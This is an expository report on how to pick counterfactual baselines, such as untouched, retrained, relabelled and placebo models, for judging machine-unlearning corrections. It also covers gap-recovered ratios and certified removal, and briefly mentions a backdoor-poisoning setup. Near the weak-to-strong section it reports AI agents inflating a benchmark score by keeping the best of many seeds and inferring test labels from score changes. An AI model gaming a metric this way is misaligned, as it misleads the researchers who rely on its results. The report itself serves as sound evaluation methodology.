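# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for judging post-hoc model corrections

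## What a model correction is and what it can be compared with

A post-hoc correction changes an already trained machine-learning model to undo the effect of some of its training data, or to fix a behaviour, without retraining the model from scratch. Developers use corrections when they learn after training that some of the data was private, wrong, tampered with or dangerous. They can compare the corrected model with the original model, a model retrained without the bad data, or a model retrained on repaired data. Each of these can serve as a counterfactual baseline, meaning the model that would have existed under a stated alternative history. Whether the correction worked depends on the baseline, because the same corrected model can beat one and fall well short of another.

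### How bad data gets into a model

A model of this kind consists of many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed way of using them to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Training usually starts from random weights or from those of an earlier model. The training procedure takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels (the loss), and shifts the weights a little to lower the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. After many passes over the data, called epochs, every example has influenced the weights. Nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular photograph, and deleting the photograph from the data set does not change the trained model.

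Training also does not distinguish right labels from wrong ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labeled by human annotators. Between 9% and 40% of the labels are wrong, depending on which of the annotators' answers one uses. After 40 epochs, the models reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels.

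*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model trained on it can learn to answer "chair" for that picture, while a model trained on everything else would not. Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score measures this difference. It is the probability that a model gives the example its label when the example was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. The score is already a counterfactual comparison, between training sets that differ by one photograph.

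Data can be bad in different ways. In the scenario for a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, a model guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then asked for their data back. The photographs had no defects, but they were private. Other data is poisoned by an adversary. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) imitated such an attack by whitening a few pixels in the corner of some training images and labelling those images as class zero, so that the model learns to answer "class zero" whenever the white patch appears. They also swapped labels between cats and dogs, an error that could come from a misread annotation guideline without any adversary. Data can also be accurate and lawful to hold but still hazardous, such as text from which a model learns to help someone make a weapon.

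### Corrections, and some notation

The obvious remedy is to remove the bad data and train again, but retraining is slow. In experiments on Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs with an estimated 20% of labels wrong, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) needed 422 minutes to retrain a modest image classifier. The most accurate of the corrections they tried in *Forget or Fine-tune?* took 41 minutes. For much larger models, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to retrain each time a new batch of problem data is found. Their report on the NeurIPS competition, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describes a cutoff for any entry that took more than roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

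A correction starts from the trained weights instead. The simplest is fine-tuning, which trains the model for a few more epochs on the good data alone, in the hope that the bad associations fade. Gradient ascent reverses the usual update on the bad examples, so that the loss on them rises. Random labelling gives each bad example an arbitrary label and trains briefly on these and the good data, which disrupts what the model had memorised. De Santana and Cordeiro allowed ten epochs for each of these methods on their smaller image datasets, compared with 200 for the original training. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct method, which trains the model a little further on freshly corrupted examples, records the direction in which the weights move, and then moves the original weights the opposite way.

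Some notation makes the comparisons exact. It mostly follows Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*. Let D be the training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose effect the correction should remove, and the retain set R = D ∖ F is the rest. Train is the training procedure. It is randomised: the starting weights and the order of the batches can change from run to run, so Train(D) stands for a whole distribution of models and any actual model is one draw from it. A correction takes a trained model and a forget set and returns a new model:

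corrected model = Correct(Train(D), F)

Many corrections also use R. The subtraction method of Mozafari and colleagues needs only new examples with the same kind of corruption, and no part of D.

One more symbol is useful. Let B be all the bad data in D, whether or not anyone has found it. When people ask for the deletion of their own records, their requests settle what has to go, and F = B. With wrong labels or poison, F is usually just the part of B that somebody has managed to find. (It may also contain good examples that a detector flagged by mistake, a complication left aside here.)

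### The reference models

The untouched model is Train(D), before any correction. It represents the history in which nobody noticed the problem, or somebody noticed and did nothing.

The feasible retrained model is Train(R). Its training data excludes the bad examples that have been found but still includes the undiscovered ones. A developer with enough money can build it if the data and the training recipe still exist. The recipe has to stay the same, or the comparison mixes the effect of F with the effect of other changes. For example, Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts, then built the reference by replaying the same stream of training text without the forget set. They still treat the result as one realisation of retraining and not as the unique counterfactual, since a second run would come out somewhat different.

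The oracle retrained model, Train(D ∖ B), is trained without any of the bad data. Building it requires a complete list of B, which in practice is available only when an experimenter planted the bad data. Goel and colleagues distinguished it from the feasible model because R still contains the undiscovered part of B, so a model retrained on R learns that part again. When F = B, the two models are the same, which is why privacy researchers could long refer simply to "the retrained model".

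The relabelled model is Train(D′), where D′ is D with the wrong labels replaced by right ones. It represents the history in which the annotators made no mistakes. Unlike the oracle, which is trained without the mislabelled photographs, the relabelled model learns from them with their correct labels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) formalises this case as corrective unlearning "with replacement", in which a correction has to remove the influence of the old example and add that of the new one. The same scheme covers a poisoned image with the trigger removed and the right label restored, but not a private photograph or a weapons recipe, for which there is no corrected version. Relabelling can also introduce errors, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) cautions, so a real D′ may be less clean than the definition assumes.

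Last, a placebo correction is Correct(Train(D), F′), where F′ is an arbitrary target, such as a random sample from D of the same size as F. In this history, someone ran the whole procedure without knowing which data was bad. If the placebo helps as much as the real correction, the benefit came from the extra training or the disturbance to the weights, not from finding the bad data. Li and colleagues ran the equivalent check on retraining. Removing the examples that their detector flagged and retraining raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average over 22 settings, while removing the same number at random changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points.

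### Gap recovered

Once there is a reference model, the natural summary is the share of the distance to it that the correction covers:

gap recovered = (corrected − untouched) / (reference − untouched)

Each term is a score on the same test, usually accuracy. Mozafari and colleagues call this ratio the "recovery rate" and use the oracle as the reference. Zero means the correction did not change the score overall, and 100% means the corrected model scores the same as the reference. A negative value normally means the correction did harm. In one of their tests, the untouched model scored 60.0% and the oracle 87.4%. A random change to the weights, the same size as the real correction, lowered accuracy to 9.9%, which gives a gap recovered of −183%.

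In an example with invented numbers, a classifier trains on 50,000 images, of which 5,000 have wrong labels. Its owner has found 3,000 of the mislabeled images, so F has 3,000 images and 2,000 wrong labels remain in R. The untouched model is right on 80% of a clean test set. The owner applies a correction using the 3,000 known errors, and accuracy rises to 88%, a gain of eight points.

| Reference model | Training images | Wrong labels among them | Accuracy | Gap to untouched | Gap recovered |
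|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible retrained | 47,000 | 2,000 | 86% | 6 points | 133% |
| Oracle retrained | 45,000 | 0 | 90% | 10 points | 80% |
| Relabelled | 50,000 | 0 | 92% | 12 points | 67% |

The correction and its eight-point gain are the same in every row, and the percentages differ only because the gain is divided by a different gap. An owner deciding whether to pay for retraining with the errors found so far would look at the 133%, which means that retraining would have been a waste of money as far as accuracy is concerned. A researcher who wants to know how much of the damage from wrong labels the method undoes needs the comparison with the oracle, which gives 80%. The 67% is relevant to deciding whether to hire annotators to go through the data properly. That comparison includes two points that have little to do with the damage from wrong labels. They separate the oracle from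 the relabelled model and come from 5,000 additional correctly labelled images, and a correction that only removes information has no obvious way to supply them. A paper that reported "gap recovered" without naming its reference could truthfully give any of the three figures.

On Food-101N, de Santana and Cordeiro's uncorrected model scored 71.30%, and retraining without the flagged photographs gave 74.19%. Random labelling reached 73.10%, which closes 62% of that gap. But the gap is under three points and they ran each method only once, so a shift of half a point in any of the three scores would change the percentage considerably.

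The formula also fails when the reference is no better than the untouched model, which sometimes happens. In another experiment, de Santana and Cordeiro replaced 30% of the training images with arbitrarily labeled pictures of things outside the ten classes. The untouched model scored 95.11%. Retraining without those pictures gave 93.77%, apparently because even pictures with meaningless labels had taught the model something about images in general. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 93.31%. Both differences in the formula are then negative, so it gives a recovery of 134% even though fine-tuning made the model 1.8 points worse. Papers that report the ratio should therefore include the underlying scores.

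### Improvement and equivalence

Gap recovered compares scores, so it measures whether and by how much the model improved, but not whether it became the model that would have existed. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of a test set can disagree on as many as 20% of the images, if their mistakes never overlap. A corrected model could therefore recover exactly 100% of the gap to the oracle and still make errors the oracle would not have made. In the invented example, recovering 133% of the gap is good for an owner who wants accuracy. But someone who has to show that the corrected model is equivalent to Train(R), as machine unlearning in the strict sense requires, would need to explain why it scores two points above the reference.

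The two aims can also conflict. Goel and colleagues note that removing private but accurate data typically makes a model somewhat less accurate, whereas removing corrupted data ought to make it more accurate. Yoon and colleagues describe a sharper case, in which a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, the model gets better at mathematics in general, and the company then has to remove the solutions' influence. If the aim is a better model, or at least one that is no worse, the company should keep the skill and stop the model from repeating the solutions. To recover the model that would have existed without the solutions, it would also have to remove whatever part of the skill that model would lack.

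## The untouched model and placebo corrections

The untouched model is usually the first baseline and takes the least work, because anyone who corrects a model already has it. If the corrected model answers differently from the untouched one on the forget set, the correction had an effect, and if it does worse on unrelated questions, the correction had side effects. The comparison cannot show that the forget set no longer influences the model, because answers can change for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

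### Different answers from the same weights

The clearest case is a guardrail, which changes what users see but not the model itself. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of guardrail against fine-tuning. One was a prompt placed before every question, such as an instruction to answer as if the model had never known about Harry Potter. The other was a filter, a separate check that blocks questions or answers on a forbidden subject. Neither changes the model's weights, so the effects of the training data on the model remain.

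Some of these guardrails did well. In the TOFU benchmark, a model is first trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and some of those authors must then be removed. The prompt had no effect on TOFU, but a filter that searched for the removed authors' names blocked 92–100% of the questions about them and none of the others. Nearly every TOFU question contains its author's name, so this is more a finding about the benchmark than about forgetting. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, a filter lowered biology accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5%, half the reduction achieved by RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous text.

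The simple versions did worse in later tests. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, adapted the filter of Thaker and colleagues to two newer models. It refused 33–76% of the hazardous questions, depending on the subject and the model, and 15–28% of harmless exam questions. Pan and Wang's own filter, which also leaves the model untouched, groups the forbidden material by topic, has a language model write a refusal rule for each group, and checks new questions against the nearest rules. It refused at least 93% of the hazardous questions and about 3% of the harmless ones.

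Comparing a correction with a model that never saw the data changes the verdict. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested two prompt-based methods on TOFU. They scored how closely each method's answers about the removed authors matched those of a model trained without them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 with two authors to remove, but 0.001 and 0.006 with twenty. Three of the four fine-tuning methods stayed above 0.9 throughout. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because it is based on a statistical test, which detects smaller differences with 400 questions than with 40. But one of the two prompt-based methods barely changed on the accuracy measure its inventors had used, going from 64% to 60%.

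A model never trained on an invented author would probably make up an answer to a question about them, so a refusal reveals the filter. Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters would fail TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, but reply that someone who can only send questions to a model has no retrained one to compare it with, and that for this user a refusal may well be the better answer. More elaborate guardrails can come closer to a retrained model's behavior. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes one that detects forbidden prompts and corrupts their numerical encoding, which produces outputs similar to those of retrained models. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that the knowledge is still in the model, and that hostile prompts or further training may bring it back.

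A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a useful baseline for a correction that changes them. If both score the same on a test, the test does not measure whether the data's influence is gone, and a developer who cares only about that test could skip the correction and use the guardrail.

### Ability that came from the removed data

The untouched model is most useful as a baseline for exposing side effects. The Harry Potter prompt lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Losing knowledge of Harry Potter can hardly explain a drop that large, so the untouched model's 57.7% is a fair standard, and the drop from it shows that the prompt damaged the model's performance.

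A correction should not always preserve all of a model's ability outside the forget set, because some of that ability may have come from the data that has to be removed, as with the mathematical solutions a company had no right to use. When Li and colleagues removed a random 35% of the training photographs from one food data set and retrained, accuracy on new photographs fell from 70.3% to 68.6%. If those photographs had belonged to people who wanted them back, a developer whose corrected model still scored 70.3% would need to explain why it did 1.7 points better than a model that never saw them.

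RMU reduced accuracy on general virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing among four options gives. WMDP classifies general virology as knowledge to keep, so the whole drop looks like damage when compared with the untouched model. However, a model that had never read expert papers on dangerous viruses would probably know less general virology too. Some of the drop may therefore be a proper consequence of the removal, but comparison with the untouched model can't show how much.

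### Whether removal helps, and whether the correction delivers it

Showing that the data was harmful requires comparing the untouched model with one retrained without the data, and showing that the correction undid the harm requires comparing the corrected model with the retrained one. A rise in accuracy after the correction is not enough to establish either claim.

In *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, Vedernikov (2026) studied corrections to a model for engagement recognition, the task of judging from video how attentive someone is. Annotators disagree about attention, and the difficult clips tend to cluster by person because one person's clips share the same camera, habits and expressions. Vedernikov therefore removed all of a person's clips together. He trained a classifier on everyone, then put the one, three or five people with the highest average loss on their training clips in the forget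 set. For each forget set, he corrected the trained model and, separately, retrained it from scratch without those people.

The correction changed only the last layers of the network. Its objective kept the loss low on the remaining clips and raised it on the forgotten ones. One further term held the weights near their old values, and another held the predictions on the remaining clips near those of the untouched model. The last term is a sensible way to limit unwanted changes, but it also builds in the assumption questioned above. Where the removed people had influenced a prediction about somebody else, it pulls the model back towards the influenced prediction.

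Vedernikov calls the retrained model the oracle, but in this report's terms it is a feasible retrained model, because a high loss only suggests that labels are wrong. Nobody knows whether these people's labels were wrong or whether other bad labels remain. The percentages of clips classified correctly were as follows.

| Data set | People removed | Untouched | Corrected | Retrained | Gain from retraining | Gap recovered |
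|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngageNet | 1 | 68.91 | 69.75 | 69.93 | 1.02 | 82.4% |
| EngageNet | 3 | 68.91 | 70.49 | 70.68 | 1.77 | 89.3% |
| EngageNet | 5 | 68.91 | 70.12 | 70.40 | 1.49 | 81.2% |
| DAiSEE | 1 | 64.74 | 65.30 | 65.53 | 0.79 | 70.9% |
| DAiSEE | 3 | 64.74 | 66.09 | 66.20 | 1.46 | 92.5% |
| DAiSEE | 5 | 64.74 | 65.86 | 65.98 | 1.24 | 90.3% |

Retraining beat the untouched model every time, though only by a point or two, so removing the people improved these scores. The correction achieved most of that gain. With three people removed, it came within 0.2 points of retraining on both data sets and took about a quarter as long as a full training run. If retraining had lowered the accuracy, a correction that raised it would have to have done something other than remove those people's influence.

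Retraining improved accuracy less with five people removed than with three. Vedernikov attributes this to the fourth and fifth people, whose clips were partly useful for training. But the correction raised the loss on the forgotten clips more than before. Measuring success by the change from the untouched model on the forget set would therefore have favored the largest removal, even though removing three people gave better accuracy.

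Training the untouched model a little longer on the remaining people recovered 37% of the gap on EngageNet and 23% on DAiSEE, so some of the improvement comes from extra training alone and not from any push against the flagged people. The study didn't apply the same procedure to three people chosen at random, so we can't tell whether the choice of people mattered.

### Placebo corrections

A placebo correction provides that missing comparison. The best worked example is the audit by Li and colleagues, although their remedy was to retrain rather than adjust the existing model.

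The audit looks for wrong labels that a model has already memorised. For each training example, it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss on that example. It drops the signs and rescales the sizes to add up to one. What remains is a pattern of where in the network the example calls for change. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but leaves this pattern largely intact. The audit averages the patterns of all examples with the same label, and then measures how well an example fits a label y:

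fit(y) = similarity to the average pattern for y − highest similarity to the average pattern of any other label

A picture of a cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern that differs from the dogs' patterns because of the picture and from the cats' patterns because of the label. Under the label-swap rule, the audit picks the closest other label, recomputes the example's pattern with that label, and flags the example if the fit is better than with the original label. The rule needs no threshold or clean data.

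Li and colleagues then ran the retraining check described earlier, with the same recipe and random seed as the original training. Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings. The table includes the setting where the placebo, removing the same number of examples at random, lowered accuracy the most and the setting where it raised accuracy the most. Each figure is an average over five runs. "Classifier A" and "classifier B" are the two types of image model they used.

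| Training labels | Share removed | Untouched | Flagged removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% scrambled (A) | 56.4% | 48.1% | 94.7% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% human errors (A) | 29.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| Food-101, 40% scrambled (B) | 34.8% | 70.3% | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Food-101N, errors from the web (A) | 14.2% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10H, 5% human errors (B) | 1.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 96.4% |
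| CIFAR-100, clean (A) | 1.2% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.9% |

The random removals take out correct and wrong labels in proportion, so the share of wrong labels stays about the same. In the CIFAR-10N row, 97.5% of the flagged examples were mislabeled, and removing them cuts the share of wrong labels in the remaining data from 40% to about 16%. Both retrained models were trained on the same number of images, so the 16-point gap between them can only come from which images were removed.

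The last row is a different control, in which the whole procedure runs on clean labels, so there is nothing to fix. The audit removed at most 1.2% of the examples, and retraining changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. This is reassuring, although removing so few examples was unlikely to do much harm.

Random removal is also an easy placebo to beat. A stricter test compares the correction with a crude way of targeting bad examples, such as removing those with the highest loss. Averaged over the 11 noisy settings with classifier A, the untouched model scored 77.3%. Retraining scored 77.5% after random removal, 85.8% after removal by loss and 90.2% after removal of the flagged examples. Removal by loss, which takes one pass through the data, therefore achieved much of the improvement over the placebo, and the label-swap rule added another 4.4 points. This is also relevant to the engagement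 study, since Vedernikov ranked people by loss. Li and colleagues found that loss becomes a poor guide once a model has memorised its wrong labels, though averaging over all of one person's clips may make it steadier.

The serious competitor to the audit is confident learning, an established method that splits the training data into parts, here four, and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. A label is suspect if the model confidently predicts a different one. Removing as many examples as confident learning flagged gave 90.3%, practically the same as the audit.

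On average, 94% of the examples the audit flagged were mislabeled, compared with 85% for confident learning. On the clean version of CIFAR-100, where every flag is a false alarm, the audit flagged 1.0% of the examples and confident learning flagged 4.6%. But confident learning misses fewer wrong labels. It flagged 93% as many examples as there were wrong labels, compared with 74% for the audit. The audit is the better choice for someone who wants to delete flagged examples without looking at them, while confident learning might be better for someone with annotators to check the flags.

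Li and colleagues report that their audit takes 14 seconds, about a hundredth of the roughly 23 minutes that confident learning needs for four additional trainings. However, the 14 seconds cover only 5,000 images, while confident learning covers all 50,000. The audit's running time grows in proportion to the number of images, so the full set would take a little over two minutes. That is still about a tenth of the time confident learning needs, and the audit also works on a model whose training recipe has been lost.

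None of this tests a post-hoc correction, because every model in the comparison except the untouched one was trained from scratch. The equivalent test for Vedernikov's method would be to run his update on several random sets of three people and see where the result for the real forget set falls among them. Four such placebos would take less time than one retraining. The retrained model needs the same comparison with random removals. Its gain of 1.77 points on EngageNet is about as large as the biggest shift Li and colleagues got from removing examples at random. The comparison is loose, since their largest shifts came from discarding a third or more of the data, while Vedernikov removed three people out of 90. On the other hand, their figures are averages over five runs, and Vedernikov reports no repeated runs.

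### Small gaps make unstable percentages

Small gains also distort the percentages in the last column of the engagement results. EngageNet's validation set has 1,071 clips, so the 1.77-point gain with three people removed is 19 clips. The corrected model gained 17 clips, which gives the reported 89%. One more correct clip would have raised that to 95%. With one person removed, the reported 82% is 9 clips out of 11, and with five people removed, 81% is 13 out of 16. The clips come from only 11 people, so a model that happens to do better on one person can gain several clips at once.

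Because the gap is the denominator, an error in the corrected score has this effect:

change in gap recovered = error in the corrected score / (reference − untouched)

An error of half a point shifts the result by 28 percentage points on EngageNet, but by only three in the CIFAR-10N row of the audit, where the gap is 17 points. Errors in the reference distort the result in a similar way. If a second retraining had gained only one point over the untouched model, the same correction would have recovered 158% of the gap, and readers might have concluded that the correction was better than retraining. For EngageNet, "17 more clips correct, against 19 for retraining" is therefore more informative than 89.3%, in which the decimal place is meaningless.

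Research on weak-to-strong generalisation calls the same ratio "performance gap recovered". In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. The small model's accuracy counts as 0%, and the accuracy of a large model trained on correct labels counts as 100%. The large model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, but only around 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median over 22 language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training objective to favour the large model's own confident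 answers over the labels. The median was a good choice because a single task with a tiny gap can badly distort an average of ratios.

Here the zero point is the weak supervisor, not the large model before it saw any weak labels. A large model may be better than its supervisor from the start, and Burns and colleagues found that prompting the largest models with a few correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. They aimed to draw out existing ability, so this is not a flaw in the experiment. But a high percentage does not by itself show that the weak labels taught the model anything. Showing that would require a comparison with the untouched large model, suitably prompted.

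The measure is still in use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adopts the formula unchanged. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies it to image classifiers across 19 kinds of image corruption. In 11 of them, the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor, which makes the ratio negative.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to maximize the ratio in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% within five days. The researchers had deliberately picked a weak and a strong model that were far apart in performance, which keeps the denominator large. But the agents could still inflate the numerator, because they could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Some trained with many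 random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct test labels from how the score changed.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods worked elsewhere. The best one also worked on new data sets in mathematics and programming. They tried another, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

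## Retraining without the data as the definition of success

Machine unlearning defines success by the feasible retrained model, Train(R), which is trained on the retain set R alone. A correction succeeds if nobody can tell the corrected model apart from Train(R). Machine unlearning uses this baseline because comparing the corrected model with the untouched model or a placebo can't show that the forget set has stopped influencing it.

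### From equal predictions to equal distributions

Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" and this standard in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They called a correction complete if the corrected system gives the same prediction as one retrained without the data on every possible input, and they measured the percentage of test inputs on which the two agree. The predictions don't have to be right, so if the retrained system mistakes a harmless file for a virus, the corrected one should too.

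For simple models, matching the retrained model exactly takes little computation. A naive Bayes spam filter depends on its training messages only through counts, such as how many spam messages contain the word "prize". If 300 of 1,000 spam messages contain it and one of those 300 is removed, the share becomes 299/999, which is what a fresh count of the remaining messages would give. Cao and Yang updated counts this way to remove a sample from a detector of malicious JavaScript in under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

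Most training procedures are randomised, however, so there is no single retrained model to match. Cao and Yang accepted a correction if it matched any model that retraining could have produced. This is lenient, because a correction could always return the same model, even one that retraining would produce only once in a million runs, and still pass.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, closed that gap. One of them had received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, saying that some participants had withdrawn their data. Their definition requires the correction to produce every possible model exactly as often as retraining would:

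Correct(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R)

This is exact unlearning, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still defines it this way. Retraining satisfies the definition trivially, so the difficulty is doing it faster. Ginart and colleagues did this for clustering, which sorts records into groups around central points. One of their two methods rounds the positions of these points during training, so deleting one record usually doesn't move them. The method checks whether they would move and retrains only if they would. Triantafillou and colleagues note in their report on the NeurIPS competition that the only known way to unlearn exactly in a deep neural network is to retrain all or parts of it.

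### What ε and δ mean

The approximate version allows small differences. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted it from differential privacy, a guarantee that the result of a computation barely depends on any one person's data. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

Pr[Correct(Train(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(R) ∈ S] + δ

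Pr[Train(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Correct(Train(D), F) ∈ S] + δ

S could be all the models that label a certain photograph "cat". Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and correction, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, while δ (delta) allows for outcomes that break this limit. When both are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

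Suppose 10% of retrained models would label the photograph "cat", and δ is zero. With ε = 0.1, the share of corrected models that do so must be between 9.0% and 11.1%. With ε = 1, it can be from 3.7% to 27.2%. If δ is 0.01, an outcome that retraining never produces can occur in up to 1% of corrected models.

ε also limits how well an observer can guess whether a given model was corrected or retrained, when the two are equally likely. A result that Triantafillou and colleagues used to score the competition implies that, with δ = 0, even the best observer is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, barely better than chance, but 73% for ε = 1 and 95% for ε = 3, so even a seemingly small ε of 3 permits a difference that an observer could detect almost every time.

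The guarantee is a property of the correction procedure, so inspecting one corrected model cannot establish it. Guo and colleagues require it to hold for every data set and every removed example, whereas the competition required it for only one data set and one forget set.

Corrected weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that the removed example was in the data, so closeness is not enough. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that only one training example affects the seventh weight, and that training without it leaves the weight at exactly zero. If a correction shrinks the weight from 7 to 0.001, anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the example was in the data. The definition above rules out this correction for any δ below 1, because a nonzero seventh weight has probability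 0 under retraining and 1 under the correction.

For linear models, Guo and colleagues solved the problem by removing most of the example's influence with a single calculated update and hiding the rest with random noise added during the original training. If there is so much noise that training hardly depends on any single example, even an unchanged model meets the definition. But most models trained with that much noise are considerably less accurate.

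Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, objected to adding noise during training when nobody might ever ask for a deletion. They changed the reference from Train(R) to Correct(Train(R), ∅), a retrained model that has gone through the same correction with an empty request, which lets a method wait until the correction to add noise. A procedure that sets all the weights to zero whatever the request would pass this comparison perfectly, so they also count how many examples a method can remove before the expected loss on new data rises more than 0.01 above the best achievable. For a class of well-behaved training problems that excludes deep networks, their method can remove on the order of n/d^(1/4) examples, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of weights. Methods that add noise without taking into account which examples are to be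 removed can remove at most about n/d^(1/2). With a million examples and 10,000 weights, that is roughly 100,000 examples for their method and 10,000 for the others, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

They also point out that a model that perfectly matches retraining can be worse than the original. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin once, and 500 get heads, so the estimated chance of heads is 50%. If 100 of the people who tossed heads withdraw their data, the estimate falls to 44.4%. Retraining without their data gives exactly the same figure, so ε and δ are both zero, but the estimate is now further from the truth.

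### The argument for the standard

The case for retraining as the standard has three premises: a deletion request concerns a specific set of data, the influence of that data is the difference that training on it made, and the model without that difference is the one trained without the data, Train(R). If all three hold, a correction fulfills the request when its result is indistinguishable from Train(R), and any remaining difference is either leftover influence or damage.

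The standard assumes that a request concerns a specific set of data. This is plausible when someone closes an account and wants its records deleted, but less clear when someone wants their photographs removed from the training data of an image generator. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ask whether the forget set should include family photographs with other people in them, or pictures where the person is in the background. Each answer gives a different forget set and therefore a different retrained model, and the standard doesn't determine which to use. Bogen and colleagues conclude that retraining, which researchers often call the "gold standard", can be hard to carry out and to interpret as a baseline.

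Other requests name a subject. Yoon and colleagues note that "forget Stephen King" could refer to facts about his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film adaptations. They conclude that someone has to set a policy for such cases, and that "machine unlearning" should mean only removing a precisely specified set of data. Triantafillou and colleagues, in their paper on unlearning and untraining, make almost the same distinction but use the opposite terminology. They call removing specific examples "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set contains only samples.

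In their example, a model classifies shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three still recognises the circles because the data contains many others, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. If the aim is to remove the concept of a circle, the reference has to be a model trained without any circles. Building that model requires a complete list of the circles in the data. Many requests to remove a concept have no identifiable forget set, so they need another baseline.

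If influence is the difference that training made, a correction should remove only what the model knows because it trained on the forget set, and keep whatever it would have known anyway. Duplicates cause a problem for this premise. Suppose a phone number appears on two web pages, and either page alone is enough for the model to learn it. A model retrained without one page would still know the number, so by this definition neither page has any influence on its own, although together they are the only reason the model knows it. A request to delete one page would therefore require almost no change. If the request covers both pages, or a second request follows the first, the reference is a model trained on neither, which would not know the number. The premise therefore works only if the forget set includes every copy.

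The choice of baseline could decide a copyright dispute. A company accused of copying an artist's work might retrain its model without that work, obtain a similar picture and argue that the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because copies and imitations of the work may remain in the data. A quite different picture would also be weak evidence that the work was the cause, since two models trained on the same data can produce different pictures by chance.

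**The retrained model is the one without the difference the forget set made.** Whether this holds depends on what counts as part of training. The malicious JavaScript detector that Cao and Yang studied first uses the data to choose which program features to examine, then trains a model on those features. Repeating only the second step on R would keep features chosen partly from the forget set. The same problem arises if a developer chose the training settings by seeing which worked best on D. Strictly, Train(R) would have to include making those choices again.

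Using Train(R) as the baseline also assumes that a company that could not have used some data would have carried on with less, when it might well have bought other data to replace it. The assumption may be unrealistic, but it means nobody has to guess what the company would have bought, and it does not credit the model with data it never saw.

A more technical problem arises because developers usually train language models in stages, starting with a large general text collection and then fine-tuning on several smaller data sets in turn. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested corrections that use only gradients computed on the forget set, with models of 1 to 14 billion weights. Models that had gone through the same stages in a different order reacted differently to the same correction. Their loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,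 varied by more than 20% depending on the order. A correction that uses only the forget set has no information about this history, so it cannot be relied on to reach the retrained model. This seriously limits a popular family of methods, but it does not suggest a better reference or show what a correction could do with the retain set or a record of the training.

### A skill learned from data the company had no right to use

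The standard is most demanding when the forget set taught the model something general. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on mathematical solutions that another company's model had written, which that company's terms forbade using for training. They call the resulting improvement in mathematics a derived capability, an ability that comes from the forget set but extends well beyond the examples in it.

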